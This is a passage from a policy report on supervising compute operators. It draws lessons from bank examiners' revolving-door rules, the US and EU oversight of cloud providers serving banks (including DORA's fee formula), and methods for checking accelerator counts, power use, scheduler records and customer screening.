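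State corruption is a crude measure of whether a particular examiner expected a job, so this evidence against quid pro quo is weak. The subsidy is also an estimate, because nobody can directly observe the market value of a bank's assets or their risk. To check that connections caused the leniency, the researchers relied partly on older banks' tendency to have more connections, and assumed that age does not otherwise affect the subsidy. That assumption is debatable, since old banks may differ from young ones in many ways. The most important limitation for the revolving door is that only 14 percent of the connections involved former employees of a regulator. The rest came from advisory or public service posts, such as a seat on the board of a regional Reserve Bank, whose directors take no part in supervision.

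*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) reached a more favorable conclusion about hiring former officials. Its sample covers 994 listed financial firms from 2001 to 2015, 31 percent of which had a former regulator as a director or senior executive, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. The rise alone does not show whether investors expected favors or better management.

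The firms' later behavior is more informative. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific swings in the share price shrank by about 7.5 percent of their average size. Firms also reduced their leverage, partly by paying smaller dividends. These changes did not occur when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or a former official of an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster found little sign of weaker enforcement or lower fines in the two years on either side of a hire, but they could count only public enforcement actions, so they conclude that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant." They argue that firms often hire former officials to bring risk under control, perhaps because the supervisor has asked them to. If so, supervisory pressure may have caused some of the fall in risk.

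Lim and colleagues associate connections with too little capital, whereas Shive and Forster find that leverage falls after a hire. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies focus on different kinds of connections. Shive and Forster studied people who had worked for a regulator, while Lim and colleagues' study consists mostly of posts such as a seat on a Reserve Bank's board. Shive and Forster also checked what happened when a firm's chief executive won such a seat, and the firm's risk did not fall. A former examiner who runs a bank's risk department may well make it safer, while a director with an honorary post at the Federal Reserve may only make supervisors more trusting. Some conflict remains, because Lim and colleagues also found the subsidy at banks with former employees of regulators on their boards. But a bank could also become safer after a hire and still hold less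 capital than a stricter supervisor would require.

Brezis and Cariolle (2017), in *The Revolving Door*, identified 304 people who had moved between public office and one of the 20 largest US commercial banks since 1933. The five banks with the most revenue accounted for about 80 percent of them, and Goldman Sachs alone for almost 30 percent. In their theory, officials build up "bureaucratic capital" (contacts and knowledge of needlessly complex rules) and then sell it to the highest bidder, and large banks can afford more of it. They assume that this capital helps a bank only if the bank has more of it than its rivals, so society gains nothing from it.

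This concentration has little to do with bank examiners. Only 8 of the 304 people came from the FDIC and 53 from the Federal Reserve, while 26 came from the White House and 117 from bodies with no direct role in finance, such as embassies and the Department of Defense. Large banks also employ more people of every kind. Brezis and Cariolle adjust for this when they estimate an official's chance of joining a top-five bank, but the 80 percent figure is not adjusted. That figure is better evidence about political access than about whether examiners go easy on banks.

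### The one-year cooling-off rule

A cooling-off period temporarily bars departing officials from working for firms they supervised. Congress created one for bank examiners in 2004, and it took effect in December 2005. The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) explains that it covers "senior examiners", who have continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a particular bank or holding company. The work must take up a substantial part of their time and bring them into routine contact with the firm's staff. An examiner who held that role for at least two of her last twelve months at the agency may not accept pay from the bank or its parent company for a year after she leaves.

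A senior examiner who breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from working for any insured bank for up to five years, or both. The head of her agency can waive the rule if doing so would not harm the integrity of supervision. The Federal Reserve's version still had the same terms in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

The rule leaves out most examiners. A specialist who leads reviews of information systems at several banks is not a senior examiner, because she does not have lead responsibility for any of the banks. Neither is an examiner who divides her time among many small banks. The agencies reasoned that such people are unlikely to form a close relationship with any one bank.

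Even a senior examiner can avoid the restriction in several ways. If she stops examining a bank and spends her last eleven months on other work, she can join that bank the day after she resigns. She can also join a consulting firm that advises the bank, if she does not work on the bank's business herself. If she examined a bank rather than its holding company, she can immediately join another subsidiary of the same parent.

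Brezis and Cariolle found some support for cooling-off periods. In two of their three models, officials who waited longer between public office and a bank job were less likely to join one of the top five banks, which suggests that contacts lose value with time. The delay may not be the cause, however, because officials whom those banks wanted less may also have taken longer to find a job. The result also does not show that a one-year cooling-off period is long enough.

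### Disclosure and recusal

Federal rules also require an official to withdraw from matters that affect a firm while she is negotiating for a job there, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. The rule applies when a favor would be most tempting, but the agency can enforce it only if it knows about the negotiations, so she has to disclose them. An examiner who only hopes for an offer has no negotiations to disclose.

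According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, general federal law mainly limits former officials' attempts to influence their old colleagues. A former official can usually take a new job but may not use it to lobby those colleagues on certain matters.

A supervisor could also keep a record of which firms its examiners examined and where they work after leaving, and let researchers use it. Researchers could then compare each examiner's findings at her future employer with her colleagues' findings at the same firm. This would be a much better test of quid pro quo than résumés allow, though it would not prevent favors.

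### Rotation

Rotation moves an examiner to a different firm after a set number of years. It is meant to reduce cultural capture, which comes from long contact with a firm and can affect even an examiner who doesn't want to work there. The drawback is that a new examiner will know less about the firm than its managers do.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate the people who lead supervision of a large bank every five years. The FDIC does the same with its examiners-in-charge at large banks, and at small banks it does not let anyone lead more than two examinations in a row. It does not require rotation for case managers, who work mostly from regional offices, where they review examination reports, coordinate all communication with a bank and develop plans to correct its problems.

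GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) criticized this gap. Examiners responsible for two of the banks in its review described biased behavior by case managers, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks. Several examiners also reported that managers had overridden their assessments without consulting the team or giving adequate support. GAO interviewed these examiners anonymously and they were not a representative sample, so their accounts show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

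The FDIC disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it consider rotating case managers. It replied that case managers help prevent capture because they check the work of examiners who spend far more time with a bank. It also said that the Federal Reserve and the OCC have no equivalent position. GAO then limited its recommendation to case managers for the large banks that the FDIC examines continuously, but otherwise maintained it. A case manager who can overrule an examiner also needs some check, and the FDIC did not identify one in its reply.

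GAO repeated the finding in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 8, 2026 letter to the FDIC's chairman, and its recommendation on rotation remained open. By then the FDIC had fixed the other two weaknesses that GAO found in 2024, which were the lack of central tracking and the lack of formal consultation with examination teams. The consultation should make it harder for one case manager to protect a bank unnoticed.

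### Whether limits on leaving deter recruits

The main objection to strict limits is that they make the examiner's job less attractive. People deciding whether to become examiners consider their whole careers, and a year without access to the best-paying employers counts against the job. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi warn in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) that tighter limits could make it even harder for agencies to find and keep talented people, unless the job improves in some other way.

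The available estimates suggest that this effect is small for the government as a whole. Tighter limits would reduce the supply of labor to the public sector by 0.14 percent, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of research by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao. Removing all limits would increase the supply by 0.07 percent, but would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. On these numbers, limits on leaving make regulation somewhat stricter with little loss of public-sector labor.

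But an average over the federal workforce may not apply to rare specialists. Most federal employees can choose among many private employers, so a ban on joining a few still leaves them many options. An engineer who examined schedulers for the proposed compute supervisor might find that only five companies run clusters large enough to need her skills. The table shows how many of the five she could not join in her first year after leaving, under three possible rules.

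| Rule | Specialist who reviews schedulers at all five companies | Examiner who leads supervision of one company |
|---|---|---|
| The current rule for banks, applied to compute operators | None | One |
| A one-year ban on joining any company she examined in her last year | All five | One, if she examined no others |
| A one-year ban on dealing with the supervisor on a company's behalf | None | None |

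The bank rule would not cover the specialist, so it would hardly deter her, but it would not protect the supervisor either. The agencies exempted specialists on the assumption that they form no close tie with any one bank, but someone who reviews the same five companies every year would know the engineers at each of them well. Those companies would also be the only ones likely to offer her a comparable job. If she offended one, she would lose a fifth of her potential employers, whereas a bank examiner in the same position could still apply to thousands of other banks.

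A ban that covered every company she had examined would close this gap, but the objection would be strong in her case. Suppose she could earn $400,000 at one of the five companies and $200,000 elsewhere. The ban would cost her $200,000, equal to a pay cut of $50,000 a year over four years at the supervisor. Her skills would also go out of date while she waited. The supervisor already could not match the industry's pay, so many engineers would probably refuse such terms.

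The supervisor could instead pay her during the waiting year. If it had 100 engineers and paid $250,000 to each of the 15 who left in a year, this would cost $3.75 million a year. The payment would cover most of her financial loss, but she would still spend a year away from the technology.

A cheaper approach is to restrict what she does in her next job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues from empirical research that limits should depend on the agency an official leaves and the role she takes. The specialist could return to building clusters at once, but for a year or two she could not prepare a company for examinations or represent it before the supervisor. This would prevent her from selling her contacts while letting her continue her engineering career. She could still be tempted to please a future employer while she was an examiner,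 so the supervisor would also need to make her disclose job talks with any company and withdraw from its examinations, and have a colleague who was not in such talks review her findings.

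## Supervisors who already examine cloud companies

Banks run much of their business on other companies' computers, and supervisors in the United States and Europe examine some of those companies directly. These programs are the closest working precedents for a compute supervisor because they send public officials into firms that operate large data centers. However, their narrower purpose is to protect the banks and other financial firms that depend on those computers, and the officials have no mandate to examine how anyone else uses them.

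### The Bank Service Company Act

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC examine work that another company does for a bank, as fully as if the bank did it on its own premises. Without such a law, a bank could prevent examiners from reviewing part of its business by hiring a contractor to do it. The act names clerical services such as sorting checks, calculating interest and keeping accounts. The FDIC also applies it to data processing, mobile banking and security monitoring, and recent examinations have covered cloud services, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025).

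The company needs no charter or license. Examiners have authority over it because it serves banks, and only over those services. If a cloud company also rents accelerators to an AI laboratory, the act gives examiners no obvious reason to look at the laboratory's computing jobs unless those jobs threaten the service to banks.

The agencies sort service providers into two groups. "Significant" providers are large and complex, and the three agencies usually examine them jointly. Examiners monitor these companies continuously and complete an examination every year, under a strategy set mainly in the agencies' national offices. Regional providers are smaller and simpler. Regional offices manage their examinations, which take place every two to four years or less often.

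Since 2020 the agencies have examined 16 significant providers. From 2020 to 2023 they carried out 55 of these examinations, 12 to 15 a year, and examined nine of the companies every year. They also carried out 118 examinations of regional providers in those four years. A joint examination spares a company three separate visits about the same systems and lets the agencies pool their few specialists.

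Examiners rate a provider in four areas:

- **Audit:** whether the company's own auditors find problems and report them to people who can act.
- **Management:** whether its leaders understand and control the risks.
- **Development and acquisition:** how it builds, buys and changes its systems.
- **Support and delivery:** how reliably and securely it runs them.

As with CAMELS, the scores run from 1 (best) to 5, and the company also gets an overall score. The report lists the most serious findings and management's response to them.

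The provider's bank customers can also read the report. If the overall score is 4 or 5, the agencies send a copy to the banks they supervise that use the company. If it is 1, 2 or 3, a bank with a contract has to ask for a copy. A bank that learns of a weakness can press the provider to fix it or take its business elsewhere. That pressure is weaker when the bank would need years to move to another cloud.

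### The inspector general's findings in 2025

In an August 2025 audit report, the inspector general could not say whether the program was effective, because the FDIC had set no measurable goals to compare its results with. The auditors did not conclude that the examinations were poor.

FDIC officials worried most that a provider's failure would cause one or more banks to fail, but they had no measure that connected examinations to that risk. The measures they had adopted by April 2025 covered things such as whether reports went out on time and whether the agency had a full list of providers, so an agency could do well on all of them and still miss a dangerous weakness.

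Better measures would be hard to design. Failures that bring down banks are rare, so a year without one is little evidence of how well the examiners work. A compute supervisor would have the same difficulty, since it too would exist mainly to prevent rare, serious events. It could at least record which weaknesses its examiners found, how long companies took to correct them, and which incidents later revealed something the examiners had missed.

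The inspector general's audit also criticized how the agencies chose companies to examine, calling the process "highly subjective, poorly documented" and in need of more quantitative analysis. The agencies considered how many banks a provider served, how large those banks were, how many payments the provider processed, and how easily banks could replace it. Providers had anywhere from 10 to more than 4,200 bank customers. The agencies were developing a common method for ranking providers by risk, but had not finished it by May 2025. Without that method, the FDIC could not be sure that its limited staff were examining the most important companies.

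Officials also had reasons to be cautious about the program's reach. They did not want to appear to endorse particular suppliers, because that might push even more banks toward the largest ones, and they did not want banks to think that managing suppliers was the supervisor's job.

The third problem was delay. Two financial trade associations told the auditors that banks still struggled to get examination reports, and that the reports were out of date when they arrived. The FDIC had recently told its regional offices to record each request and try to answer it within 45 days. That should shorten the wait after a bank asks, but it doesn't affect how long examiners take to finish the report. The FDIC accepted the audit's recommendation on goals and selection and planned to carry it out by the end of March 2026.

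### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. It sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk and puts their most important technology suppliers under direct oversight. Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), share this oversight: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

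Almost a third of the major technology incidents that financial firms reported under DORA began with a failure at a third party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Third parties here include other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology suppliers, so the share that began at cloud companies must be smaller. Two-thirds of all the major incidents caused little or no disruption to customers.

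DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The ESAs used these registers to identify the suppliers the financial system most depends on, and on November 18, 2025 they published a list of 19 critical providers, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which are also large compute operators. Others provide data centers, telecommunications, software or consulting. A supplier not on the list can apply to join it for a €50,000 fee, and the ESAs must answer within six months.

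Each critical provider has a Lead Overseer, the ESA responsible for examining it. The EBA has this role for all 19. The three agencies have pooled their staff in a single directorate that works as "one team," according to EIOPA, so the choice of agency matters less than it would if each used only its own staff.

Each provider has a joint examination team, which an ESA official coordinates and whose members come mostly from national supervisors. About 30 ESA staff and 90 outside members share an online workspace for this work, according to the EBA's *Single Programming Document 2027–2029* (2026). The national members do not fill ESA posts. The EBA counts them as contributions from their home authorities, which implies that they stay on those authorities' payrolls. Providers' fees also reimburse the costs of the teams' work, according to Grace GRC's *DORA consultation page*, which reproduces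 the law.

This arrangement gave the ESAs experienced people within months, while a new agency that trained its own examiners would have needed years. But the home authorities decide how much time they can spare, and the EBA reports that their contributions have fluctuated more than it expected. Some authorities have so few staff that they offer as little as a quarter of one person's time, which is not enough for work that needs sustained attention.

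The teams first assess each provider's risks and then plan the year's work. They can request information, investigate and inspect a provider's premises. Afterwards the Lead Overseer issues recommendations and checks what the provider has done about them. National supervisors take up the same recommendations with the banks and insurers that use the provider, so some of the pressure comes through customers, as in the United States. PwC Legal's *EU supervisors 2025 annual reports* (2026) predicts that the main test will come when recommendations force financial firms across the EU to rewrite their contracts.

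### How the providers pay for DORA oversight

The providers bear the full cost of their own oversight. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024) sets out how the ESAs divide that cost among them.

Each year the ESAs estimate the cost of oversight, including indirect costs. The estimate covers designating the providers, examining them, following up on recommendations and running the framework.

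For the year of designation, the ESAs divide the total equally among the providers on the first published list. A company that joins the list later pays the same amount for its first year, reduced in proportion if it joins partway through.

After that, each provider pays according to its share of the providers' combined turnover. Global Relay's *DORA critical third-party oversight fee calculation rules published* describes the divisor as the turnover of all critical providers, which gives:

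annual fee = total cost × (provider's turnover ÷ turnover of all critical providers)

Turnover here means revenue earned in the EU from technology services to financial firms two years before the fee year, so the 2027 fee depends on revenue in 2025. Every provider pays at least €50,000 a year.

The provider must supply audited figures by December 31 of the year before the fee. If it cannot separate out its revenue from financial customers, the Lead Overseer uses its EU revenue from those services across all customers. If it cannot separate out its EU revenue either, the Lead Overseer uses its worldwide revenue.

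Suppose there are three critical providers and oversight costs €6 million a year. Provider A earns €2,000 million from EU financial firms, B earns €980 million and C earns €20 million. The last column shows what happens if B supplies no audited figure for its revenue from financial customers and its EU revenue from all customers is €3,980 million.

| Provider | Fee in the first year | Fee in a later year | Later fee if B lacks audited figures |
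|---|---|---|---|
| A | €2,000,000 | €4,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| B | €2,000,000 | €1,960,000 | €3,980,000 |
| C | €2,000,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

In the first year C pays a tenth of its revenue from EU financial firms, while A pays a thousandth. Basing fees on turnover shares in later years removes most of this imbalance. C's share would then be €40,000, but it would pay the €50,000 minimum, so the ESAs would collect €10,000 more than they need. Under the regulation, they are expected to revise the fees if large surpluses or deficits keep recurring.

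B's missing figures double its fee and halve A's, because the total stays the same and B now appears to be a larger part of the market. B therefore has a strong reason to produce the figures. The rule encourages companies to report accurately without requiring the overseers to prove that anyone withheld information.

This method protects the overseers' income better than the OCC's does. The OCC fixes its rates and collects less when banks shrink. The ESAs divide the cost of oversight among the providers, so they would collect the same total even if every provider's revenue fell by half. If one provider left, the others would pay more the following year. That would be useful to a compute supervisor with few firms, although the departure of a large one could still leave a gap until the next round of fees.

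The two-year delay would matter more in AI than in banking. If an operator's revenue doubled every year, its fee would be based on a quarter of its current revenue. The supervisor would still collect its full costs, but slower-growing operators would pay part of the fast-growing operator's share. A levy on compute operators could avoid this by using a more recent measure of their size.

### Money, staff and results in 2026

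The budgets for DORA oversight are small. ESMA (2026) budgeted for €3.12 million in fees from critical providers in 2026. The EBA put its oversight costs that year at €3.21 million, before administrative overheads. EIOPA has the same number of posts, so if its oversight costs about as much, the total is roughly €9.5 million, or €500,000 per provider. At the OCC's 2026 rates, a bank with $1 trillion in assets pays about a hundred times that amount. The sums were smaller in the year the providers were designated. ESMA's *Annual Accounts 2025* (2026) show €581,731 in DORA revenue.

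The three ESAs have 30 posts for this work, ten each. At the end of 2025 the EBA had filled six of its ten, counting two people who had accepted offers but not yet started, and it planned to fill the other four in 2026. The original plan included many junior posts. The ESAs have asked to convert 11 of the 30 to a higher category because, the EBA says, the work is complex and the market for technology experts is tight. The EBA faces the pay gap even though the industry covers the salaries.

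For 2026 the ESAs estimated that examinations would take the equivalent of 84 full-time staff. They could supply 24 themselves and expected 54 from national authorities, which left them six short. The EBA gives an average of 4.4 full-time staff per provider, which matches the 84 needed, while the 78 expected would provide 4.1. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the largest bank holding companies in 2014. The European teams have a narrower job, since they examine only technology and its importance to financial firms. Even so, the EBA calls its staffing limited for companies of this size and complexity.

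Running the framework takes more people. In 2025 the ESAs held 17 meetings of one coordinating body and four of another, and choosing the critical providers took the equivalent of seven full-time staff. The EBA expects such work to need 8 to 11 people a year, none of whom can come from national authorities. Together with the staff shortfall for examinations, this leaves a gap of 14 to 17 people. A compute supervisor that borrowed examiners from several agencies would have similar administrative work, and a small one might spend much of its time on coordination.

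The ESAs have requested nine more posts for 2027 to 2029, three for each agency, and hope to cover the rest of the gap through efficiencies. The providers would pay for these posts, but the EU's budget authorities still have to approve them. According to the EBA's *Single Programming Document 2026–2028* (2025), the EU institutions refused its earlier request for 11 additional posts. Those posts were for other work, such as banking rules and cybersecurity, and would have been publicly funded, so the refusal is weak evidence that the EU will also refuse posts funded by the providers. It does show that a supervisor with secure income may still not control how many people it can hire.

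The ESAs planned three kinds of examination work for 2026. They would monitor all 19 providers, starting with a phase for the teams to learn how each company worked. They would review the providers' contracts as a group. They would also investigate particular subjects in depth or inspect sites at selected companies. The EBA says the ESAs kept the scope and length of this work to the minimum that would still be useful.

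It is too early to judge the European results. As of July 2026, the ESAs had taken no enforcement action against a critical provider, according to PwC Legal, and public sources do not yet describe a completed examination. The EBA aims for providers to make a first batch of corrections in 2027. The American program has a much longer record, but its inspector general could not measure its effect, so neither program shows how much examining a cloud company reduces the risk of a serious failure.

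### The British regime

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. Their rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it.

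Many of the same companies serve banks in both Britain and the EU, so the authorities have good reason to share what they find. The ESAs sign cooperation agreements only with foreign authorities that protect confidential information as strictly as EU law does. According to EIOPA, they have judged the confidentiality rules of the two British regulators equivalent. A compute supervisor would need similar agreements with foreign counterparts, because the largest operators have clusters in many countries.

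### What these examiners would still have to learn

All three regimes examine resilience, meaning a provider's ability to keep its services running safely and recover when something breaks. An examiner might ask whether a bank could still make payments if a data center lost power, or whether an intruder could reach its customers' data. A compute supervisor would also want to know whose jobs were running and what they were for. A cluster could earn the best rating for resilience while a customer used it to train a dangerous model, because the training would not make the cluster any less reliable.

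The existing examiners would also need new legal authority to supervise compute. They can examine a cloud company's work for a bank because the bank is already under supervision. An AI developer that rents accelerators usually has no equivalent supervisor, and its computing jobs may contain trade secrets. A new law would have to specify which records examiners could see and how they must protect them.

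Much of their skill would still be useful. These examiners know how to test who can log in to a system, who can change it, and whether anyone can alter its records without being detected. A compute supervisor would need those tests before it could trust a scheduler's records. The examiners also know how to trace a service through subcontractors, which matters when one company owns the building, another owns the accelerators and a third rents them out. They can judge whether a provider's internal auditors are independent, and they are used to checking whether a company has corrected a problem.

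Supervisors who examine cloud companies have less practice in recognizing a large training run, checking an operator's count of its accelerators, or tracing a customer's true owners. The first two skills are more common among engineers who have run clusters. Bank examiners who specialize in money laundering know something about ownership, but an expert on cloud security may not. An examination team would therefore need people from several backgrounds, and an experienced cloud examiner might be better suited to leading it than to doing all of its technical work.

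Few such examiners are available to recruit. The American program carries out about 14 examinations of significant providers a year, and more than half of the FDIC's advanced IT specialists were eligible to retire in 2024. The European teams rely on national authorities that are also short of staff. A compute supervisor that hired even a dozen experienced people from these programs could noticeably weaken oversight of the cloud companies that banks depend on.

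## What an examiner of a compute cluster would have to check

A supervisor examining a compute operator would have to find out how many accelerators the operator has, which customers used them and for how long, and who those customers really are. Bank examination, ordinary auditing and the way engineers build clusters suggest ways to check this.

### Counting the accelerators

An examiner would start by requesting purchase contracts, delivery notes, a list of serial numbers, a network map and several months of power readings. One company may not hold all of these. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the research institute Epoch AI. A third company, Crusoe, developed the site. A license that bound only one of the three would leave the examiner without some of the records.

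The basic test compares the serial numbers with the machines. The examiner picks numbers at random from the purchase records and asks to see those accelerators. If 1 percent of a building's 50,000 accelerators were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. She also picks machines on the floor and looks for them in the purchase records, because a sample drawn from the records cannot include an accelerator that the operator left out. Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips with unique identifiers, which would give examiners a list that the operator did not write.

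An examiner could also use the network to count the GPUs. In a reference design published by the chip maker NVIDIA (2025), each rack holds 18 trays, and each tray has four GPUs and four adapters for the network that joins the racks. A building with 50,000 of these GPUs should therefore have about 700 racks and 50,000 connections to that network. A separate management network, which ordinary users cannot reach, connects to a small controller in every tray. A network engineer could use it to draw up a live list of machines while the examiner watches.

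Most discrepancies would have ordinary explanations. Operators keep spares, send faulty parts back to the manufacturer and install large deliveries over several months. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and according to Epoch AI, the first building became fully operational in late September. In between, the purchase records would have shown many more accelerators than were running. Repair tickets and shipping papers should support such an explanation. If they don't, the operator may have sold chips to a buyer it was not allowed to supply, or may be running machines it has not declared.

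### Estimating the number from electricity use

Power readings give the examiner a check that does not rely on the operator's inventory:

accelerators = peak site power ÷ (overhead × computing power draw per accelerator)

The overhead is the site's total peak power divided by the peak power of its computing equipment. It is always above 1 because cooling, lighting and electrical losses also use power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes an overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence about a site. NVIDIA's design needs 1.2 megawatts (MW) for eight racks with 576 GPUs in total, or 2.083 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the power for the switches and other supporting equipment.

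Epoch AI's best estimate for Abilene is 147 MW of total power per building, which gives:

147,000 kW ÷ (1.4 × 2.083 kW) ≈ 50,400 accelerators

Epoch AI puts the number in the first building at about 50,000. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures rely partly on the companies' disclosures about the site. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Accelerators per building |
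|---|---|
| Central estimate | 50,400 |
| Lowest and highest of six estimates of site power (139 and 190 MW) | 47,700–65,100 |
| Overhead of 1.2 instead of 1.4 | 58,800 |
| Newer GB300 racks instead of GB200 | 47,400 |
| Computing power wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way | 36,000–70,600 |
| Average power mistaken for peak power | 30,200–40,300 |

The row for newer racks uses the maximum of 140 kilowatts per rack in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, plus 14 percent for equipment outside the racks. The factor of 1.4 comes from Epoch AI, which expects about 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within that factor of the true value. A fair error range for an outsider's estimate is therefore 36,000 to 71,000 accelerators. The last row shows the mistake of working from monthly electricity bills. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI,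 so an examiner who used the bills would miss 10,000 to 20,000 accelerators.

An examiner with access to the meters would do better than an outsider. If one meter covers only the computing equipment, she does not have to guess the overhead. She still has to know which chips are installed and how heavily they were being used when she took the reading. Even then, 500 missing GPUs would change the building's power by only about 1 percent. She can detect an undeclared hall full of machines from power readings, but she would probably have to check serial numbers to find a few missing racks.

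If a cluster uses more power than expected, the cause might be a hot week, an inefficient cooling system or undeclared accelerators. Telling these apart takes an engineer who knows data centers. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another in satellite images of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and as a result estimated its capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

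### Reading the scheduler's records

NVIDIA's design includes Slurm, a widely used scheduler. A user submits a job requesting, for example, 512 GPUs for up to 48 hours. Slurm puts the job in a queue and gives it a priority, which can depend on how long it has waited, how large it is and how much the user's group has run recently. When enough suitable machines are free, Slurm assigns them to the job and starts it. Slurm's accounting database can record the user, the account to charge, the machines, when the job was submitted, started and ended, and whether it finished or failed.

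Many cloud companies use Kubernetes instead. It runs packaged programs called containers. To place each container, it rules out machines that do not meet the container's requirements and ranks the rest. By default it deletes its log of events after about an hour, so an examiner would need the history the operator had saved in another system.

The examiner would request the job records, the scheduler's settings, the list of customer accounts and the bills. An engineer should look at the settings first. The scheduler Slurm, for example, does not count GPUs in its accounting unless an administrator turns this on, so a gap in the records may be an oversight. Someone could also have deleted entries, which the engineer could investigate by comparing the database with backups and with logs on the machines.

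The next step is to add up accelerator-hours. One accelerator-hour is one accelerator assigned for one hour, so a job that holds 512 GPUs for 48 hours uses 24,576. An invented cluster of 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month:

| User | Hours in the scheduler | Hours billed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 2,800,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Customer B | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 |
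| Customer C | 300,000 | 320,000 |
| The operator itself | 1,500,000 | None |
| No job recorded | 1,400,000 | None |
| Total | 7,200,000 | 4,120,000 |

Customer B used 200,000 hours that it did not pay for. The operator may have given it a credit after machines failed or a new-customer discount, and either should appear in the contract or the accounts. If neither does, the examiner would ask whether someone was giving away computing time or hiding a customer's real usage. Customer C paid for 20,000 hours in which it ran nothing. That is normal if it had reserved machines and left them idle, but it could also mean that job records are missing.

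The 1.4 million hours without a job are not suspicious in themselves. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, says that clusters with several clients often use only 30 to 40 percent of their capacity. But idle accelerators draw much less power than busy ones. If machines with no recorded job drew nearly full power for days, they were doing work that the scheduler did not record. Engineers may have been testing new equipment, in which case there should be maintenance logs for the same days.

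Some customers rent whole machines and run their own scheduler on them. The operator's records then show that a customer had 4,000 accelerators for a month but not how the customer divided them among jobs. The examiner would need the customer's own records, or would have to assume that a single job could have used the whole rental.

### Comparing usage with a reporting threshold

A supervisor might require a report when someone trains a model with more than a set number of calculations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ for most models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The examiner can convert hours into calculations:

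calculations = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak calculations per second × share of peak speed achieved

Each GPU at Abilene can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 8-bit precision, a common format for training. If Customer A's jobs ran at 40 percent of that speed, its 2.8 million GPU-hours came to about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. At that rate, the customer would pass the European threshold in the first month and reach 10²⁶ in five months. If its jobs somehow ran at full speed, it would reach 10²⁶ in two months.

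The examiner could therefore be sure that Customer A had not reached 10²⁶ on this cluster in its first month, at least in 8-bit training, but after two months she would have to ask. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for operators to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

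These totals are upper limits on the hours this operator supplied for any one model. Customer A may have spent the month on fifty small experiments, or on answering its own users' questions with a model it had already trained. It may also have used other operators' clusters, whose hours do not appear in these records. Only a supervisor that examined several operators could add up the customer's hours across them.

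### What the logs cannot reveal

The scheduler's log lists each job under whatever name the customer gave it. It would look much the same whether the job trained a model to design proteins for medicine or for weapons.

An examiner could learn a little more from patterns of use. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and accelerator activity. Nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work. Even 95 percent accuracy can produce many false warnings when training runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software were right about 95 percent of jobs of each kind, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

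The software also cannot show whether a training run is dangerous. To find out, the examiner would need to ask the customer for its training plan and safety test results, and would need colleagues able to judge them. This is closer to supervising AI developers than supervising compute operators, but a compute supervisor could at least identify which customers to ask.

### Examining customer screening

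To examine customer screening, the examiner would request the operator's written policy, a full customer list, the files on selected customers and a log of alerts, which are automatic warnings about unusual customers or activity. She would check whether the customer list was complete by comparing it with the accounts in the scheduler.

She would then take a judgmental sample of the largest, newest and most unusual customers and a random sample of the rest. Each file should show that the operator confirmed the customer's legal identity, found out who owns it and asked what it planned to run. She could compare the stated purpose with the hours used. A company that said it would edit photographs and then used 2,000 accelerators for a month may have changed its business or rented them to someone else.

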